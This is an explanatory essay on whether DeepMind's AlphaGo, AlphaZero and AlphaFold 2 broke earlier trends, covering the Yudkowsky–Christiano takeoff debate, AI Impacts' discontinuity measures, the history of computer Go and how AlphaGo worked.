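# AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2: sudden jumps or continuations of trend?

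## The three systems and what "discontinuous" means

AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 are artificial-intelligence systems from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. AlphaGo played the board game Go, AlphaZero played Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Each did better than most people expected of AI at the time. Researchers who think about the future of AI have since argued about whether these results broke from the earlier trend or continued it somewhat faster. The question matters to them because some expect very capable AI to arrive in a sudden leap, and these systems are among the few recent cases where anyone can try to measure one.

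### What each system did

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Programs played it badly for decades because the number of possible continuations is enormous and nobody could write a good rule for judging who was ahead mid-game. From about 2006 the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by sampling many continuations and exploring the promising ones further. AlphaGo kept the search and added neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many internal weights to fit examples. DeepMind trained one network to propose plausible moves, using about 30 million positions from human games, and then improved it through self-play, in which the program played against itself. Another network learned to estimate the winner from the position alone. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European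 champion, by five games to none, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play, starting from the rules and using no human games. It used the same algorithm for all three. In matches of 100 games, it beat the leading chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, and won 60 Go games against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's previous Go program. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the training games, while the finished program played its matches on four. Training compute is the computation used to build a system, and run-time compute is the computation the system uses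 while working. The two can differ enormously, and a fair comparison between an old program and a new one may have to correct for either.

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of the chain cheaply, but measuring the shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 uses the sequence, together with related sequences from other organisms, to predict the positions of the protein's atoms. In 2020 it finished far ahead of every other entrant in CASP, a blind test of protein structure prediction that takes place every two years. An earlier version of AlphaFold had come first in 2018.

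### The exchange of 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center in 2021, works on the same danger but disagrees with him about how it will arrive. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* paragraph by paragraph in a chatroom, and they then argued about it directly. Others joined the conversations, which continued until late November, and MIRI published the logs almost unedited.

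Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten, puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, so even a slow takeoff would change the world at a frantic pace. Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful system, someone will have built a slightly worse one that has already had large effects. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

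Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay ordinary until an AI crosses some threshold, after which the end comes within days or less. He thinks a precursor can contain nearly all of its successor's technology and have almost none of its effect. For example, he argued that AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques, yet broke the trend in Go-playing strength. He also cited AlphaFold 2, which shocked specialists even after they had adjusted to the first AlphaFold. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky greatly overestimated the break in trend. He estimated the gain in Go at a few years' worth of progress and attributed it to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had previously set the record.

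They also disagreed about how quickly AI would cross the human range, the span of ability from weak human performers to the best. Christiano expected AI to cross it slowly on many tasks, and he read Yudkowsky's view as implying that AI would go quickly from much worse than people to much better.

AlphaGo is used as evidence about how fast an AI takeoff would be, and the speed matters for safety. If takeoff is slow, Alexander explains, people will see it coming, test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and have time to involve governments. If it is fast, whatever is needed to make AI safe has to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, and a single developer may control the outcome. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so Yudkowsky and Christiano argue from precedents, and they choose different ones. Alexander's list for Yudkowsky includes nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers,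 Bitcoin, AlphaGo and AlphaFold; for Christiano it includes the Industrial Revolution, chess programs, ships and world output. Alexander calls this reference class tennis and complains that with enough comparisons to choose from, one can get whatever result one wants. DeepMind's systems have an advantage over most of these precedents because they are AI, they are recent, and the performance of earlier systems is on record.

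### The scales: Elo, stones, CASP and GDT

An Elo rating is a score of playing strength in which the gap between two ratings implies an expected share of wins. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system for chess. If one player's rating exceeds another's by $\Delta$ points, the stronger player should score, counting a draw as half a win,

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Only rating differences are meaningful, so a rating of 2,800 in one pool of players need not equal 2,800 in another. Lopsided results also make the difference hard to estimate, because a 5–0 sweep is compatible with any sufficiently large gap. Yudkowsky wondered in 2021 whether Elo still measures the same thing far above human level, where there are only a handful of programs to compare, and Christiano agreed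 that it becomes very unreliable there.

Go players also measure strength in handicap stones and dan grades, which are older than Elo. When opponents are unequal, the weaker one places extra stones on the board before play starts, and the number of stones that makes the game even is the difference in strength between them. Dan are the grades of strong amateurs and professionals. Among amateurs, one dan corresponds to about one stone, and the scale runs up to about seven. Professionals have a separate scale from one to nine dan with much narrower steps, and an amateur 6 dan is usually weaker than a professional 1 dan. One stone corresponds to more Elo points among stronger players, because they waste less of a head start, so a trend that looks straight in stones can curve in Elo.

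CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but have not yet published. Groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures. Because the structures are unpublished, a method cannot succeed by having seen them. The test proteins change each time, though, and some rounds are harder than others.

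The main score, GDT (global distance test), runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a predicted structure matches the measured one. The assessors lay one structure over the other and calculate the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their measured positions. The score is the average of those four percentages. A prediction that puts 40% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 70. Unlike Elo, GDT has a maximum, so scores cannot keep rising at a constant rate for long.

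### Counting a jump in years

A gain of 600 Elo points or 30 GDT points is hard to judge by itself. AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace has led, converts such gains into years. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected from the earlier trend, and measures its size by how many years early the result came. A jump of 10 to 100 years is "moderate" and one of at least 100 years is "large". Anything under ten years does not count.

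AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation. Take the last result before the new one, with value $v_0$ in year $t_0$, and the new result, with value $v_1$ in year $t_1$. Let $r$ be the average yearly gain over the earlier period. Then

$$\text{years ahead of trend} = \frac{v_1 - v_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

Suppose the best program for some game was rated 1,000 in 2000 and 1,400 in 2010, a gain of 40 points a year. In 2012 a new program reaches 2,000. Its gain of 600 points would take 15 years at the old rate but took two, so it is 13 years ahead of trend and counts as a moderate discontinuity. Now suppose progress had sped up after 2008, when the best program was rated 1,250. The trend from 2008 to 2010 is 75 points a year, and at that rate the same gain would take eight years. The new program is then six years ahead, which is not a discontinuity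 by AI Impacts' threshold.

A result's baseline is the earlier trend it is judged against, and setting one means choosing a metric, a period, a field, and which inputs to correct for. AI Impacts treats most trends as either linear or exponential and calculates the yearly rate from the two end points of the period it has chosen. For an exponential trend, it does the same calculation on logarithms, so if ships double in size every 20 years, a ship four times as large as the last represents 40 years of progress. Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, it gives a discontinuity of zero if nothing happens for a century and then the whole century's expected progress comes at once.

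The group's own cases show how much the baseline matters. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per weight of explosive, but not clearly ahead in explosive power per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s was around 400 years ahead if ships are expected to grow exponentially. But naval ships of the period had been growing faster than that, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and measured against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Ships, which Christiano's side cites as an example of smooth progress, can therefore support either side. Land speed records contain no jumps of more than ten years when measured against one straight line through all of them, but four when measured against a series of shorter lines.

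Because of this looseness, Grace and her colleagues also judged, case by case, whether the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any reasonable continuation of it. They called the cases that passed "robust", and they say this judgment was subjective.

### What the search found, and what it left out

AI Impacts investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from bridge spans to superconductors. The 88 jumps in the table come from 63 events, because one event can produce jumps in several trends. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. These include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb.

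| | 10 years or more | 100 years or more | Robust | Robust and 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps. It collected around ninety suggestions through a Facebook question, a Quora question, a cash bounty and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, then pursued those for which it could find data. About a third of the trends contained a large robust jump, a figure AI Impacts regards as something like an upper bound for technology in general. The data are also rough. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, expected more work to turn up many small corrections, but would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries. The total was still higher than she had expected when she began.

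The metrics that jumped most were often ones that few people were trying to maximise for their own sake. Sixteen trends were in product features, such as the size of ships, and averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Grace leaves open whether trends are smoother when more effort goes directly into them. Christiano's explanation of AlphaGo depends on a similar idea.

The search covered only two AI trends and found no ten-year jump in either. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend that was only two years long. The ratings of the best chess programs, on a list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, rose so evenly from 1984 to 2018 that Grace remarks on a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend. An earlier AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development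 of AGI*, dates what seems to be the same bump to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people in all areas.) The two estimates differ by about a quarter, even though they come from the same group and the curve is smooth.

AI Impacts' published cases do not include Go, though the group had planned to look at it. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere quotes a list of research projects on which AI Impacts called recent Go programs a particularly important case to check, by Elo rating "adjusted for hardware". Anyone who measures the jump in Go has to decide whether to make this adjustment for compute.

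AI Impacts considered AlphaZero as an argument for expecting sudden progress in AI, but did not investigate the facts behind it. The group had heard the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity, at least in playing several games with one system. Grace and her colleagues answered that one case among many lines of AI research would change their view little. They added that it was unclear whether anyone had put effort into that metric, and if nobody had, there was no trend to break. They would raise their estimate of a jump on the way to AGI only if recent AI progress included at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, in a metric that had been a focus of earlier effort. The requirement of earlier effort weakens Yudkowsky's examples if Christiano is right about how little effort had gone into Go.

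### Three things people mean by the word

People disagree about AlphaZero partly because they use "discontinuity" in different senses. Grace uses it for a new system that does far better than the best previous one, which is what the formula measures. Others use it for a sudden gain during one system's training, as when a program learns little for days and then improves steeply in an hour. A third meaning is a change in the rate of progress, where the new system may not be far ahead at first but progress is faster after it.

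Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, found that people who attached the label to him usually had his view wrong. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, his response to essays on takeoff by Christiano and Grace, says that nobody claims AlphaZero had massive discontinuities in its learning curve. It adds that AlphaZero wasn't just the program that beat Lee Sedol with a little more training. DeepMind had taken the design apart and rebuilt it, and the result was on a "qualitatively steeper learning curve". Soares expects the same of AGI. Different groups will build systems in different ways, each system will improve along its own curve, and some of the curves will be very steep early on. He compares this to a search engine, whose quality rises sharply between not working and working a little. He thinks the real disagreement is over whether most improvement in early AGI will come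 from existing systems moving up their curves or from new systems that start on steeper ones.

Grace replied that she usually means one system doing much better than a previous system. She does not see why a leap during training would matter unless it makes the finished system discontinuously better than its predecessor, and in that case one may as well talk about the finished system. This deals with training curves fairly well, but it answers Soares's point about steeper curves less well, because a record of finished systems shows a new curve only after it has overtaken the old one.

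In his own comment in the same post, Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of argument from trends. Some treat average rates of technological progress as information about an underlying process, namely how much output a given input produces. Others merely place AI in a class of ordinary technologies and conclude that anyone who expects something unusual needs strong proof. He found it hard to tell which kind Grace was making.

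Jumps and changes in the rate of progress tend to coincide. Of AI Impacts' 38 trends, 15 had at least one fairly sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress. For example, the highest known temperature of superconduction rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until the jump of 1987, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Changes of rate also complicate the counting of jumps, because after two jumps in a row, though not after one, AI Impacts starts a new, steeper trend at the third point. DeepMind's Go programs came out in quick succession between 2015 and 2017. Under this rule, the first AlphaGo would be compared with the slow trend of its predecessors, while a later version might fall on a new trend and show no jump.

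The Atlantic flight of 1919 shows how a record can hide a technology that is improving faster. Ships held the speed record for the crossing, and it rose slowly for about eighty years. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their progress didn't affect the record because none could fly far enough to cross. When one had the range, Grace writes, it crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner, which put it some 350 years ahead of the trend for carrying a military payload. Someone following only the record would have had no warning, though the progress of aeroplanes might have provided one. In Go, the corresponding evidence would be neural networks that were improving quickly before 2015 while still weaker than the best programs.

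## Computer Go before and after AlphaGo

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. How well it played is unknown. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 and that one passed the best human player in 2017, so crossing the human range took more than thirty years. Progress was uneven during that time, so the size of AlphaGo's jump depends partly on which years one takes as the trend.

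### From beginner to strong amateur

The early programs seldom played in human tournaments and so had no proper ratings. The best record of their strength comes from the Ing Foundation's prize matches. From 1985 to 2000 the foundation held a yearly computer Go tournament, and the winning program could then play three trainee professionals, usually in their early teens and about as strong as an amateur 6 dan. The program began with a large handicap, and the prizes grew as the handicap shrank, up to 40 million Taiwanese dollars (more than a million US dollars) for a win on equal terms. Nick Wedd, who lists matches between people and programs on computer-go.info, records that Goliath won at 17 stones in 1991 and that HandTalk won at 15 and 13 stones in 1995 and at 11 stones in 1997. Three programs then tried at nine stones, the last in 2000, and lost every game.

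In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) finds that these results show a little under one stone of progress a year, in bursts. She compared them with the guesses of people in the field and with later ranks on KGS, an internet server where people and programs play each other. Overall, she estimates that programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and that faster hardware accounted for roughly half of the improvement.

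Handicap games could be a misleading measure of these programs' strength, because a person who knew a program's habits could beat it even after giving it a very large handicap. In 1998 Many Faces of Go lost to three trainees who each gave it nine stones. The same year Martin Müller, an amateur 5 dan, gave it 29 stones and won.

A chess program scores the positions it reaches with a formula, so a faster computer lets it look further ahead. Go programs had no good formula, and from about 2000 to 2006 extra processor power improved them little.

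Monte Carlo tree search removed the need for a formula. The program plays the game out from the current position to the end with fast, partly random moves and records who won. Each of these games is called a rollout. The program keeps a tree of the rollouts' opening moves, with a count of wins for each. It steers new rollouts towards moves that have been winning, while still trying moves it has sampled only a few times. In September 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, the best-known rule for this balance. A machine with more processors can play more rollouts, so hardware began to help again. In the experiments that Grace collected, each doubling of computation added around 100 Elo points, and the gain shrank as the number of rollouts grew. The quality of the rollouts mattered too. MoGo, one of the best programs of 2008, played as well with 64 rollouts as FatMan, a weaker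 program, did with 1,024.

Results against professionals improved quickly. In August 2008 MoGo, running on 800 linked computers, beat the 8-dan professional Myungwan Kim after receiving a nine-stone handicap. By 2012 Zen and Crazy Stone were the leading programs. According to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), Zen's rank on the KGS Go server rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. In March 2012 Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, first with a five-stone handicap and then with four stones.

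After that, the handicap against the top professionals stopped falling. In March 2015 Cho Chikun, also 9 dan, lost to the program DolBaram when he gave it four stones and beat Crazy Stone when he gave it three. That November Lian Xiao, a 7 dan, beat DolBaram with handicaps of four and five stones and lost with a handicap of six. In even games Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German amateur 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen by the same score in 2015.

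In computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, Wedd puts all these opponents on one scale. He counts a professional grade as a third of a stone, which makes a 9-dan professional equal to a notional amateur 9 dan, and he counts a handicap of $n$ stones as worth $n - \tfrac{1}{2}$. Zen's win over Takemiya at four stones then corresponds to about 5½ dan, close to its rank on KGS. Goliath's results in 1991 correspond to about 12 kyu. Kyu are the grades below dan, running from about 30 for a beginner down to 1. The improvement is roughly 16 grades in just over twenty years, or three-quarters of a stone a year, a little slower than Grace's figure. Between March 2012 and late 2015, the same scale shows almost no progress. A trend line through the whole record therefore gives a quite different prediction for 2016 from one through its last few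 years.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1991 | Goliath | three young amateur 5 dans | 17 stones | won 3–0 |
| Nov 1997 | HandTalk | three trainee professionals | 11 stones | won 2–1 |
| Aug 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, professional 8 dan | 9 stones | won |
| Mar 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, professional 9 dan | 4 stones | won |
| Mar 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun, professional 9 dan | 3 stones | lost |
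| Oct 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, professional 2 dan | none | won 5–0 |
| Mar 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, professional 9 dan | none | won 4–1 |
| Mar 2016 | Zen | Koichi Kobayashi, professional 9 dan | 3 stones | won |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie, professional 9 dan | none | won 3–0 |

### The neural networks of 2014 and 2015

During the flat years, researchers were also trying convolutional networks, outside the main competition. These neural networks were designed for images, and a Go board can be treated as an image of 19 by 19 points. Researchers can train such a network on records of human games to predict the next move, then have it play the move it gives the highest probability, without any search.

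In December 2014, two papers reported convolutional networks that predicted human Go moves. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014), from the University of Edinburgh, described a network that predicted the human move 41% and 44% of the time on two collections of games. It consistently beat GNU Go, an older program without Monte Carlo tree search, and took some games from Fuego, a strong program that used it. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported 55% accuracy, which it equated with that of a 6-dan human. Without search, this network beat GNU Go in 97% of games and matched a Monte Carlo program that simulated two million positions per move. Two of the group, Aja Huang and David Silver, worked at DeepMind and later helped build AlphaGo.

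In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) of Facebook then trained a 12-layer network to predict the next three moves instead of one. It guessed the human move 57% of the time, two percentage points better than the network of Maddison and colleagues. Yet Tian and Zhu's best network won 73% of its games against the open-source program Pachi running 100,000 rollouts a move, compared with 11% for the older network. Accuracy at predicting moves was evidently a poor guide to playing strength, since most moves are easy to guess and a few hard ones decide the game.

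Tian and Zhu put their programs on KGS between August and November 2015. Playing without search, the first settled around 1 dan and the third at 3 dan. They estimate Clark and Storkey's network at 4 or 5 kyu from its games against other programs, so networks without search had gained six or seven grades in about a year. The third network was still weak in local fights, which require reading out exact sequences, and adding Monte Carlo tree search helped with this. The combined program, darkfmcts3, reached 5 dan, level with Zen and Crazy Stone, and came third in a KGS tournament in January 2016. Tian and Zhu say it would have won but for a fault in its clock management. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay from just before the Lee Sedol match, Miles Brundage writes that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS that month, reportedly because it had begun to use neural networks.

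Unlike the Atlantic speed record, computer Go showed visible signs of a coming jump. In 2015, neural networks that played without search were gaining several grades a year, while the established programs were not improving.

### How AlphaGo worked

DeepMind announced AlphaGo on 27 January 2016 with a paper in *Nature*. The program combined four trained parts with a tree search.

The first part was the policy network, which gives a probability for every legal move. It learned from human games played on KGS and predicted the human move 57% of the time, the same as Facebook's network, so AlphaGo's advantage did not come from predicting human moves better. DeepMind also trained a much smaller and cruder predictor for rollouts, which was right only 24% of the time but took two millionths of a second per move.

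The next step was to improve the policy network by self-play, in which a copy of the network played complete games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the weights to make the winner's moves more likely in similar positions and the loser's less likely. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) describes how the procedure drew opponents at random from previous rounds, so that the network had to do well against a variety of players. The new network played better than the original.

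The value network, which estimates who is winning, came third. It needed many positions labelled with the eventual winner. Whole human games made poor training material because successive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result, so a network can memorise the games without learning to evaluate positions. DeepMind therefore had the improved policy network play itself and collected 30 million positions, each from a different game, according to *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017).

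AlphaGo chooses a move by building a search tree, repeating four steps many thousands of times. It follows the highest-scoring moves down from the current position until it reaches a position outside the tree. It adds that position and uses the policy network to assign probabilities to the possible moves. It then estimates who is winning and uses that estimate to update the score of every move on the path. When the search ends, it plays the move it visited most often.

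The score in the first step balances what the search has found so far against what the policy network suggests. AlphaGo Zero later used nearly the same rule, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes as

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result so far of move $a$ in position $s$, $P(s,a)$ is the policy network's probability for it, $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to it, and $c$ sets the weight of exploration. Suppose the search has made 100 visits to a position and $c$ is 1. A move with a probability of 0.4, 80 visits and an average result of 0.55 scores about 0.60. A move with a probability of 0.1, 4 visits and an average result of 0.45 scores 0.65, so it gets the next visit despite its worse average. Its exploration bonus shrinks as it gets more visits, so if its results stay poor, the search turns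 to other moves. A move to which the policy network gives almost no probability is hardly ever visited, so the search concentrates on a few of the hundreds of legal moves.

To estimate who is winning in a new position $s_L$, AlphaGo mixes two judgments. One is the value network's estimate $v(s_L)$, and the other is the result $z_L$ of a single rollout played to the end with the small, fast predictor:

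$$V(s_L) = (1-\lambda)\,v(s_L) + \lambda\,z_L$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the program relies on the value network only, and with $\lambda = 1$ on rollouts only. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that in DeepMind's tests the program reached about 2,200 Elo with the value network only, about 2,400 with rollouts only, and nearly 3,000 with a mixture of the two. The large gain from combining them suggests that they make different mistakes. A rollout plays a fight through to its end, but badly, while the value network's estimate reflects much better play but is only approximate.

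The original policy network, trained on human games, guided this search, and the improved one only produced training data for the value network. The original was the weaker player but worked better inside the search, which needs several candidate moves to compare. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) suggests this is probably because people consider a range of promising moves, whereas self-play had taught the improved network to concentrate on one.

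Many of AlphaGo's settings had no obvious right value. DeepMind tuned them repeatedly with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past trials to choose which settings to try next. DeepMind reports in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018) that, before the match with Lee Sedol, tuning alone raised the then-current version's win rate in self-play games from 50% to 66.5%. That is about 120 Elo points, slightly more than Grace's estimate for a doubling of hardware.

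### The matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

Fan Hui played AlphaGo from 5 to 9 October 2015, with an hour each and then 30 seconds a move. He lost all five formal games but won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. Press reports rarely mentioned those wins. Fan was a 2-dan professional, a little over two stones below a 9 dan on Wedd's scale, so beating him did not show that AlphaGo could challenge the best players.

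Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, played AlphaGo five months later. Each side had two hours, followed by three extra periods of one minute. Lee lost the first three games, won the fourth and lost the fifth. In those five months, AlphaGo had improved from about 3,100 to 3,739 Elo on DeepMind's scale. In May 2017 a stronger version called Master beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, by three games to none.

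Grace dates the end of the human range to 2017, based on Master's three wins over Ke Jie and one later result. Three wins do not prove that Master was the better player, but in October 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero had beaten Master in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasons that if Master could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, Zero would win more than half. This reasoning relies on the assumption that Elo differences add up across opponents, as do most ratings above human level.

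The other programs followed within about a year. In March 2016 Zen beat Koichi Kobayashi, a 9 dan, with a three-stone handicap, and that July it beat Cho Hye-yeon, also a 9 dan, with two stones. Later in 2016, running on four graphics processors, it played Cho Chikun without a handicap and lost two games to one. In March 2017 Zen and a new Chinese program, Fine Art, each beat the 7-dan professional Ryo Ichiriki on equal terms. Zen also entered that year's World Go Championship, where it won one of its three games against leading players from China, South Korea and Japan. DeepMind had published its method by then, so Zen's programmer and others could copy the value network.

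### What hardware added

AlphaGo used far more run-time compute than its rivals. The version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run neural networks fastest. Crazy Stone ran on a few dozen CPUs. Brundage used the *Nature* paper's tests of AlphaGo on different machines to examine how much of the jump came from the hardware. The ratings below are approximate.

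| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | about 32 | none | just under 2,000 |
| AlphaGo, one machine, one GPU | 48 | 1 | 2,200 |
| AlphaGo, one machine, eight GPUs | 48 | 8 | just under 3,000 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,100 |

DeepMind treats a 230-point Elo advantage, which gives a 79% chance of winning, as roughly one amateur dan on KGS. On the smallest machine, AlphaGo was therefore only about one grade better than Crazy Stone, and perhaps no better than the newest version of Zen, which DeepMind did not test in the paper. More hardware alone raised its rating from 2,200 to over 3,000, from amateur to professional strength. Going from one GPU to eight added about 700 points, more than 200 per doubling, but going from eight to 176, with 25 times as many CPUs, added only about 200 more in total.

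Taken at face value, this means hardware accounts for about 900 of the 1,200 points between Crazy Stone and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. I would put it lower. The one-GPU machine was badly balanced for AlphaGo, because its many search threads had to queue for a single chip to evaluate positions, so 2,200 probably understates what the method could do on modest hardware. Facebook's program is a better comparison. It used 44 GPUs to reach 5 dan, five times as many as the single-machine AlphaGo, although with far fewer CPUs, and was still only level with Crazy Stone and Zen. The single-machine AlphaGo was about 1,000 points above them.

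More thinking time has much the same effect as more chips, because it lets a program search more positions. DeepMind's hardware tests allowed about two seconds a move. Brundage extrapolated the trend to about five minutes a move, closer to the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, and got a rating of around 3,500, roughly equal to Lee's. He warned that the gains might not continue at that rate.

Run-time hardware cannot explain the gains in playing strength after October 2015, because later versions used less of it. The version that beat Lee ran on 48 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. According to a chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), these drew about a quarter as much power as the chips in the version that beat Fan Hui. Computation fell by less than power did, because newer chips do more work for the same power. Master and AlphaGo Zero each ran on four TPUs and were rated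 well over 1,000 Elo points above the version that beat Lee.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, learned without human games. Its network received only the positions of the black and white stones, while earlier versions had also received features designed by Go experts. It used one network instead of two, with separate outputs for move probabilities and the likely winner. It also dropped rollouts and used only the network to evaluate positions.

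Training began with random weights and therefore random play, and it repeated one cycle:

1. The current best network plays games against itself, using tree search for every move. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists the settings as 25,000 games in each round and 1,600 simulations for each move.
2. For every position, the program stores how the search divided its visits among the possible moves, and who went on to win.
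3. The training procedure adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's division of visits, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.
4. The new network replaces the old one if it wins at least 55% of a set of test games.

The cycle works because the search plays better than the network alone. By looking ahead, it corrects some of the network's mistakes, and the network then learns to avoid them without looking ahead. The next search starts from this better network and improves on it again. A 55% score is a lead of only about 35 Elo points, so a large improvement required many small ones. DeepMind trained the original AlphaGo's networks without search and added it afterwards.

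After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had beaten Lee Sedol 100 games to none, and after 40 days it had overtaken Master. The table's figures of 3,739 for the Lee version and about 4,500 for the three-day Zero come from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which takes them from DeepMind's 2017 paper. The other figures are approximate values from Silver and Hassabis's chart.

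| Program | Run-time hardware | Elo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | CPUs | 1,900 | |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | 176 GPUs | 3,100 | beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4 TPUs | 4,500 | beat the Lee Sedol version 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,800 | beat Ke Jie 3–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 4 TPUs | over 5,000 | beat Master 89–11 |

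Silver and Hassabis credit most of the improvement to the new algorithm. Training without human games probably contributed less to Zero's rating than the headlines suggested. Master started from human games and was still rated about 1,000 points above the version that played Lee Sedol, and Zero was only a few hundred points above Master.

### How far to trust the ratings

A program's rank on KGS depends on its hardware and the time limits. Operators can run a program on any hardware, and often use a bigger machine for important events. Zen first reached 5 dan with 26 processor cores, in games at about 15 seconds a move. Fast games favour programs because people blunder under time pressure. Wedd's graph treats ranks from different countries and servers as equal, although they differ considerably. Still, the server ranks of 2012 to 2015 agree fairly well with the handicap results against professionals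 and with Dickhut's even matches, so estimates of the best programs' level before AlphaGo are probably right to within a stone or two.

Time limits also make it hard to compare a rating from fast games between programs with a result from a slow match against a person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* notes that the Elo of Go programs rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their thinking time, and says that people are unlikely to improve in the same way.

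The matches with people were also short. AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1, and if its true chance of winning each game was 80%, it was about 240 Elo points stronger than he was. But the 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from 28% to above 99%, which corresponds to a range from about 160 points weaker than Lee to about 900 stronger.

The largest figures come from games between programs and have two weaknesses. When one side almost always wins, a few games change the rating a lot. AlphaGo on a single machine won 99.8% of its games against other programs, which implies a gap of nearly 1,100 points. If it had lost twice as often, the gap would be about 960. Ratings also depend on which players are in the pool. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports Elo figures only as supplementary information, because adding similar or biased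 programs to a pool can change everyone's ratings, even when one player's rating is fixed as an anchor.

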